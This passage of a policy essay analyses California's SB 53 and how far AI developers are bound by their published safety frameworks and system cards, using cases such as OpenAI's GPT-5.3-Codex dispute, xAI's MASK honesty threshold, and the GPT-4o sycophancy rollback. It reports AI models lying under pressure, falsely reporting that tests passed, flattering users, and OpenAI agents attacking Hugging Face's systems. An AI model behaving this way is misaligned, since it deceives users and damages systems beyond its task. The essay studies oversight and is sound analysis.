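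New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature agreed to align its RAISE Act closely with SB 53, including the 30-day rule for changes and the ban on false statements. The main difference is the penalties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could cost a developer $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

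### What a system card commits a developer to

SB 53 can apply quite differently to two sentences on the same page of a system card. Here are some invented examples:

- *"Our classifier blocked 98% of test requests for help with biological weapons."* This is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the developer can be liable if it is false. But it describes a test the developer has already run, and doesn't oblige the developer to keep blocking 98%.
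- *"We have applied every safeguard our framework requires for this model."* If this is false, a large developer may have broken the law twice, by failing to follow its framework and by misleading people about it.
- *"We will keep this classifier running for all public users."* If the framework contains the same promise, switching the classifier off is a violation. If only the system card does, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the promise was misleading when the developer made it, for instance because the company already planned to break it.
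- *"The model rarely makes mistakes about tax law."* SB 53 doesn't apply, though ordinary consumer law might.

System cards also go out of date. Suppose the developer retrains its classifier in August and the new version blocks only 60% of the biological requests, but the June card with the 98% figure is still on the company's website. The Attorney General could argue that the company is misleading anyone who reads the card in September. The company would point to the date at the top. SB 53 doesn't settle the matter and doesn't expressly require anyone to correct an old card. The company would have to publish a new report only if the August change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification.

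The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap in cybersecurity, because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A card might falsely claim that classifiers stop people from using the model to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. If a skilled attacker would be directing the model at every step, that claim could fall outside the act, even if the attack did billions of dollars in damage.

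### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards at this level to guard against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

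The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said in the system card that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

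Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

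OpenAI's system card makes the company's position harder to defend. Gallagher reports that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI would have had less need for that caveat if it thought its rule plainly didn't apply. Still, it may honestly have intended the narrower rule, and it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model.

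Good faith might not protect a developer under SB 53, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI left them out, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely misread the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no similar rule, although one would give developers a good reason to write clearly.

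If the clarification narrowed the rule, it was arguably a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had no further obligation if the clarification only explained what the rule had always meant.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule that was much easier to check. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. For example, it might ask the model to act as the press officer of a company that has lost its customers' data, and see whether it denies the loss. The model lies if it contradicts what it believes.

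A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. xAI has a point, since programmers mostly want working code and will seldom ask the model to write press statements. But a coding model often works for long stretches without supervision and then reports what it did. If it falsely reports that all the tests passed, the programmer may ship broken software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater in this kind of work.

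xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. That may mean that the limit worked and xAI made the model more honest until it passed. It may also mean that xAI trained the model with the test in mind, and the score alone can't show which.

xAI couldn't have violated SB 53 with Grok Code Fast 1, because Newsom hadn't even signed the bill. If xAI did the same today, though, the state would have a simpler case than the one against OpenAI. Nobody disputes that 71.9 is more than 50. The only argument would be about whether the framework exempted coding models.

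### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex or xAI's limit by early December 2026. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Bonta has pursued both companies over other matters. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions an investigation opened in January into sexual images produced with xAI's Grok, and a formal investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI responded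 that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 was meant to address these kinds of wrongs, but Bonta's two claims are based on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

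The attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is partly because losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing.

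### Changing the rule first

A developer that wants to do something its framework forbids can change the framework. Suppose xAI had wanted to release its coding model in March 2026, after SB 53 took effect. It could have raised its limit on lying from 50% to 75% on March 2, released the model on March 3 with a system card that truthfully reported the model's 71.9% rate, and published the new limit and a justification by April 1. If the 30-day period for publishing changes works as it appears to, xAI would have complied with everything.

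Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it neither breaks the plan nor lies about it. Johnston told Nolan that this flexibility made OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

Defenders of the law reply that the company has to make the change public and justify it. In the example, xAI would have to explain to customers, journalists and legislators why a model that lies in nearly three-quarters of these cases is safe to release. It might well have a decent answer for a coding model, but it would then have to write the exemption into its framework, and everyone could see whether the next model qualified. A company may also decide against a change if it expects to have to defend it in public.

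The justification must also be honest. If a company lowers a standard to meet a release date but says it did so because of new safety evidence, it is probably making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Proving this would take internal documents or a witness. SB 53 helps a little by protecting employees who work on these risks when they report violations to the Attorney General.

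This reply is convincing about secret retreats but much less so about open ones. The act requires a justification but sets no standard for it, and no official has to accept it. Public criticism may also have little effect if every major developer is lowering its standards at the same time. Requiring 30 days' notice *before* a weaker rule takes effect would be a simple improvement, because regulators and the public could object while the old rule still applied.

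Vagueness is harder to fix. xAI's 50% limit was precise enough to enforce easily, but OpenAI could defend itself because its rule was arguably imprecise. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise "appropriate safeguards" and leave out the numbers. Gallagher says Anthropic has published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53. Audits can't fix this, because a company that promises very little will usually pass.

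Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where an independent board, rather than the companies themselves, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball has argued instead that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. The two positions partly overlap, since Gallagher also doesn't want politicians to write the technical details.

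Newsom now seems to be moving towards Gallagher's side. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the governor released a new expert panel's recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. Companies would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom had already signed two laws on AI auditors in September. Legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations starting December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

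Published promises would still matter if the state set baseline standards. For example, the state could require every developer to test its biology classifiers against new attacks, and also hold a developer to any stricter standard it had chosen. The developer could later withdraw its own standard, but it would still have to meet the state's.

### Fable 5 under SB 53

Anthropic said at launch and again on June 30 that it would reduce false positives, so loosening the Fable 5 classifiers did not by itself break its published word.

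SB 53 is most useful for the biology update of August 7. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, beyond what they could find elsewhere. Such help is central to the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic must be able to support its claim that the retrained classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. If its own tests had shown the classifier missing many more dangerous requests, the state could have sued. But the word "generally" makes the claim vague. It is easier to hold Anthropic to its more specific statement that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5, because a biologist with an account can test it by submitting a few.

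SB 53 applies less clearly to the cyber classifier. The Amazon researchers were directing the model themselves, so what they found may not count as a catastrophic risk. If it did, Anthropic's point that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities wouldn't help the company much, because the act exempts information already public in similar form only if it is available from a source other than a large AI model of this kind.

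Anthropic also made a promise on June 30 that would be valuable if it were binding. It proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, and how easily people can turn them into a real attack or discover them. Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. If it wrote this promise into its frontier AI framework, an unexplained delay of a week could cost it up to $1 million. While the promise appears only in an announcement, Anthropic can fall short of it without violating its framework.

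Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were new models, so Anthropic had to publish a report on each by the day of release. Whether it also needed one for the August update, or for letting eligible customers opt out of data retention, depends on how its framework defines a substantial modification. Under SB 53, California could penalize Anthropic for misleading the public about how well the biology classifier works, but could penalize it for weakening the classifier only if the framework in force at the time prohibited the change.

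## The case for leaving developers free to change safeguards

Some people think the law should let a developer replace, loosen or drop a safeguard when it judges that best. They argue that the developer knows its own system better than any official does and often has to act faster than an official could.

Few people who make this case want no rules at all. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing particular safeguards. In December 2025 Anthropic asked for a federal law that would make safety practices visible "without trying to lock in specific technical approaches". Meta, by contrast, opposed SB 53 and refused to sign the EU Code. Ball and Anthropic accept that a developer should describe its safeguards truthfully, but they object to a law that would also require it to keep particular ones.

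### Speed and mistakes

Attackers look for ways around a safeguard from the day it appears, so a developer can't promise that today's version will be enough. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, that it expects to keep its defenses against chemical and biological misuse strong enough but won't guarantee this, given "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

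OpenAI had to move quickly in August 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that staff had concluded the night before that they couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The same day, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra until it had stricter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By August 18 it had a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. A company that needed an official's approval before adding such a safeguard would take much longer to respond.

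These changes all tightened safeguards, though, and even a strict approval rule could let such changes take effect immediately. Speed is usually a weaker reason for loosening a safeguard, except when an emergency measure turns out to be much too broad, like the June classifier that kept interrupting ordinary programmers.

Developers also make mistakes about which safeguards they need. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. About a year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for stricter safeguards and should only prompt further tests. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. If a law had bound Anthropic to its 2023 policy,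 the company would have had to keep rules it no longer believed in.

Some safeguards also use a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If OpenAI found a method that worked as well with 5% overhead, hardly anyone would want the law to stop it from switching.

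It is harder to know when a safeguard is unnecessary. Anthropic adopted stricter protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer with complete freedom might reasonably have dropped the protections then. Had Anthropic done so, it would have needed to restore them four months later, when it released Fable 5, which by its own account could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

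### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Developers worry most about being bound when their competitors aren't. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops to build better safeguards while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so keeping its promise could leave the public less safe.

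Several companies have written clauses into their own rules to avoid this. OpenAI announced one in April 2025 with its revised OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
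- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause's conditions are stricter than the permission alone suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

They also allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of 10,000 harmful requests, letting 100 through, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 85%, letting 1,500 through, and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that this adds little to the overall risk because attackers can already get the same help from the rival. A third company could then use the same argument to weaken its own safeguards, citing OpenAI's model.

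*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of 12 companies' rules by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. It also found that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. SaferAI warned that when every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for all of them. It also cited the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

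Over time, Anthropic broadened the conditions under which it could weaken its own restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces this exception to the 2023 policy, which allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the policy allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

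The worry about competition is serious, but it applies to promises that one company makes alone. A law that covered all the leading developers would largely remove it, except for competition from foreign companies beyond the law's reach. Anthropic accepts this, and its policy describes the best solution as having third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, with countries harmonizing their standards. Williams and Freund think that, by this logic, the company should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

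Some evidence also suggests that a leading developer can slow down alone. Anthropic conceded in its February policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra after making a judgment under its own framework, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In November, it said it was still holding models back. These delays suggest that competition leaves more room for caution than Karnofsky expected, but they were short and followed an embarrassing attack by OpenAI's own agents, so they don't show that a company would give up its lead for a year.

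### Paying for harm

Another way to discipline developers is to let them change their systems freely but make them pay for the harm they cause. Courts would focus less on whether a company kept to its system card than on whether anyone was hurt. Companies would have a reason to improve any safeguard that wasn't working, including undocumented ones.

Steven Shavell, an economist of law, set out the trade-off between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know much more about the risks than a regulator does, as AI developers do. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

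Suppose loosening a classifier would earn a company an extra $3 million a year and raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. This adds $10 million a year in expected harm, so a company that had to pay for all of it would leave the classifier alone. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its own expected loss rises by only $2 million a year, so loosening the classifier is profitable.

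Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, or whether an older classifier would have stopped them. Liability would not have addressed the weakness Amazon found in Fable 5, because there was no known victim who could sue. Liability is a more convincing substitute for rules on ordinary harms, such as software that a coding agent breaks, than for rules on catastrophes.

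Companies can support both liability and regulation. In a proposal for a federal regime on catastrophic risk, Anthropic asked Congress not to override claims under state statutes or common law. A developer's published documents would probably matter in such cases anyway, as evidence of what it knew and how careful it was.

### Anthropic's two sets of rules

A different objection is that binding developers to their promises will lead them to promise less. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

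In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's voluntary policy was, until February 2026, the strongest commitment any frontier developer had made. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, the company would have to strengthen them or pause.

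Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. In December, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, though it could have used its existing policy as the framework that the law requires. It said that the older policy would remain voluntary.

Anthropic's announcement says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines the tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

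In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and gave a long public explanation. SB 53 did not restrict this change, because the commitment wasn't in the document that the law made binding.

Version 3.0 divides the old policy's contents into promises that Anthropic will keep whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as" its first generation, along with access controls, jailbreak bounties and security measures. The details may change as long as the protection doesn't get weaker. Much tougher security, meant to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model, is now only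 a recommendation.

Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could at similar cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a release to do so. It would still delay a *highly capable* model (roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) if it had a clear lead over its competitors and couldn't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

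To make up for the lost commitment, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the safeguards in place and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. Anthropic says it will either follow the practices in that report or track noteworthy departures and disclose them, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

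Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy, then warmed to it. They still think that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But they doubt Anthropic would have paused, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't have followed. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

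### Law or competition

Anthropic created the separate compliance framework mostly in response to the law. It published the framework just before SB 53 took effect, and explains in its newer policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May. It published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU Code, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

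Companies may have an innocent reason for writing a separate legal document. The laws define terms differently from the companies, and writing one document for the lawyers is easier than rewriting an engineering policy every time a legislature acts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will update the document as legal requirements change. But a company that wanted to be held to its detailed promises could have copied them into the legal document. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic left them out, and fear of penalties is the obvious reason.

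Competition explains the end of the pause commitment better than SB 53 does. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law. By the time Anthropic made the change, its voluntary policy was no longer its legal framework, so removing a promise from the policy brought less legal protection. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

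The law may still have contributed to Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to a company's official framework, so a promise that Anthropic's leaders no longer expected to keep could have become a legal problem wherever they published it. If that is why they withdrew it, the law made the company more candid but left the public with a weaker promise.

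Promises also get weaker when no law binds them. In August 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53, xAI replaced a framework that often used "would" to describe the company's actions with one that used "may". In its study, SaferAI found that xAI had changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it might do so, and had dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. xAI gave no clear justification. It may have made the changes because it expected binding laws, but commercial convenience would explain them just as well.

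Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a high enough threshold, its own rules would have forced it to slow down while its rivals kept going, so its staff had a strong reason to find that the model was below it. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But it is a bad idea to attach a severe automatic penalty to an honest finding when the company that makes the finding would also suffer the penalty.

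A law that let developers judge their own models and then forced them to withdraw any they judged dangerous would make that problem worse. Independent testing would reduce it, so the problem is at least as good a reason for independent testing as for leaving developers alone.

SB 53 also did not reduce what the public knows. The voluntary policy is still public, and the Risk Reports add information about models that Anthropic uses only internally. The compliance framework is broader in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks, for which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no threshold. California did not gain the power to enforce the detailed promises, but it had no such power before 2026 either, so the law still left the state better off.

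### Keeping developers candid

If companies put as little as possible into a binding document, lawmakers can decide what it must contain. SaferAI's scores suggest that lawmakers could require much more than companies now offer. The median of the 12 frameworks met 18% of the weighted criteria, and Anthropic's, the best, met 34%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would reach 54%. A legal minimum based on those best practices would contain only commitments that at least one company has already published, though publishing a commitment is easier than keeping it.

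One useful minimum for safeguards would be a standard that outsiders can test. Anthropic's promise of biology classifiers at least as robust as its first generation comes close, because testers could try the same attacks on both. Lawmakers could require this comparison in every binding framework and let developers choose the classifier.

Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a more flexible arrangement. As Gallagher describes it, the government would define the results it wanted, and private bodies that it licensed and supervised would compete to work out the technical methods. This would suit people who share Ball's doubts about officials writing technical standards, but the licensed bodies would have to compete on something other than pleasing the developers they check.

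A minimum requirement doesn't encourage developers to promise more than it requires, but legal protection for honest mistakes could. SB 53 apparently punishes even a developer's honest misreading of its own framework, so each additional promise adds to the risk of a fine. Lawmakers could waive the penalty for a developer that misread its own rule if it had written down its interpretation before the release and corrected the problem promptly once someone pointed it out. OpenAI could probably have met the first condition in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, since it disclosed its reading in the system card. The protection shouldn't cover a company that claims to have misread its rule only after a regulator contacts it.

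Letting developers tighten safeguards immediately, as device makers already can in some cases, answers the argument about adaptive attackers. Before loosening a safeguard, they would have to justify the change publicly or to a regulator. A classifier that stops a new attack but misses some old attacks would count as loosening the safeguard against those old attacks.

Requiring developers to explain changes publicly would restrict them less than it seems, because the best of them already claim to do so. OpenAI's clause about rivals requires it to acknowledge a change publicly and assess the effect on risk first. Anthropic says it will publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than SB 53's deadline of 30 days afterwards. Karnofsky has also said that when someone proposed a change to the classifiers, colleagues pointed out that the company would have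 to explain it in its next safeguards report. That is only one insider's recollection, but it suggests that a duty to explain can restrain a company even when nobody can veto the change.

The hardest case is a company that loosens a safeguard purely because a rival's is weaker. A regulator could accept that reason only if the developer showed how much of the same help attackers could already get from the rival's model. The regulator should also ask what the rival is doing wrong, since fixing the rival's safeguard would protect more people than weakening a second one.

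### The White House's voluntary approach

The Trump administration has mostly favored leaving developers free. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended on March 20, 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. The June executive order and the framework that followed it are voluntary. Trump has called a set of AI safety principles "morally binding", but that does not allow a regulator or a court to enforce them.

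Officials can use the order's early access to examine the safeguards a model will launch with, but they would need another way to learn about any that the company loosens after release.

The order also gave developers less security than a voluntary system seems to offer. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market. Even when no statute binds a developer, an alarmed official with broad powers can suddenly block its product. Some companies might therefore prefer a binding rule that specifies what they must maintain and what happens if they don't.

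After June 30, Anthropic was nearly as free to change its safeguards as this view recommends, and the main public limit on that freedom was its own voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of the policy would still have required the biology classifier that Anthropic loosened on August 7 to be at least as robust as the first generation, but it set no such minimum for cyber safeguards. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, so the text in force that summer may have been different. If these terms had not changed, the cyber safeguards over which Commerce had shut down Fable 5 were among those Anthropic was freest to change.

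## How much a later change can alter the risk

The danger of letting developers change a released system without approval depends on how much the changes affect what it does. Requiring approval wastes time if most changes have little effect. But if small changes often have large effects, a system card that was entirely accurate at release can be out of date within weeks.

The evidence differs a lot between types of change. A change can affect what a model is able to do, what it will do when asked, or both.

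### New versions and further training

In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it built on Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. On Google's automated content-safety tests, the two versions differed by about a third of a percentage point at most. An official who checked only whether the new version followed Google's content rules would have missed the large gain in reasoning ability.

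Small changes in safety are hard to distinguish from chance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a baseline model with three further-trained versions, using 200 test prompts. In one run, the baseline gave 14 unsafe answers and one of the trained versions gave 20, so the training seemed to have made the model 3 percentage points worse. In another run with the same files and prompts, that version was 5.5 points better than the baseline. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which can change one word of an answer and therefore the words that follow. A single run of this size therefore can't show whether further training made a model more dangerous.

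### System prompts

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated and built a test of how readily a model breaks into the computer systems around it while working on a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness (the software that passes tasks to a model and operates its tools). The weights stayed the same, but OpenAI changed the prompt and harness together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the prompt.

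*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a prompt often makes a model more or less cautious in general, without making it better at judging which requests are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. A stricter prompt might raise those numbers to 96 and 25. The model refuses more of both kinds, much as a classifier flags more inputs when the developer lowers its threshold. Regulators could therefore treat many prompt edits as making the model more or less cautious, even if the text never mentions safety.

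The same instruction can also affect models differently. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test with requests that look harmful only once the model combines several pieces of information. An instruction to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models safer. Its effect on 100 sensitive but harmless questions varied by model.

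In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) conclude that regulators shouldn't accept a well-written prompt as proof of safety. A developer can tell a model to "be truthful" without making it truthful. They want developers to repeat their tests, including those for unnecessary refusals, after every prompt update.

### Tools and reasoning budgets

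Google's model card also shows how much tools can affect scores. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 44.4% to 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When both could search the web and run code, Claude led by 53.1% to 51.4%.

Changing the harness, the software around a model, can matter as much as changing the model. On a test of work in a computer terminal, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in a standard harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own, a gain of 12.6 points. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro in the standard harness raised the score by 11.6 points. OpenAI reported the 77.3% itself, and these tests measure useful work rather than harm, but an attacker also benefits from a model that is better at using a terminal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that stored memory and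 workflows can also alter behavior while the weights stay the same. It recommends testing each update in the configuration that users will get.

Larger reasoning budgets have less consistent effects. Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its ordinary high setting. In Google's cybersecurity tests, however, Deep Think was no more capable than the ordinary mode, and it did considerably worse after accounting for the extra computing cost. Adding a longer-reasoning mode can therefore materially change one risk without affecting another.

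Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that before a model's first release, developers should measure what it could do if someone spent, say, $1,000 on a single problem with good software around it. If they did, a later mode with a larger budget would rarely reveal anything new. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the proposal in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, objects that building such software is a large part of the difficulty. When a company offers it ready-made, attackers who couldn't have built it themselves can pay for it.

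### Classifiers and user groups

Switching a classifier on or off can change the risk enormously, as the gap in hacking ability between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. But the disputed changes of August, September and November only partly loosened the safeguards, and Anthropic published no figures on how many more attacks got through after any of them. These changes may have been harmless. The public evidence on switching a classifier on or off is much better than the evidence on partly loosening safeguards.

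There is the least evidence about changes to who may use a model. If Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to everyone, its benchmark scores would stay the same. The change in risk would depend on how many of the new users wanted to do harm and whether they could already get similar help elsewhere. A developer can estimate that change from past misuse, but not by running the model on test questions.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

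OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

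OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. All of the changes could have passed under a rule that required each to be reviewed separately.

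The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Fortune (2025) quoted former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

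By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that its update had made the model too flattering. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterward, it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", added tests for flattery, and promised to let behavioral problems block a launch.

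### Grok, July 2025

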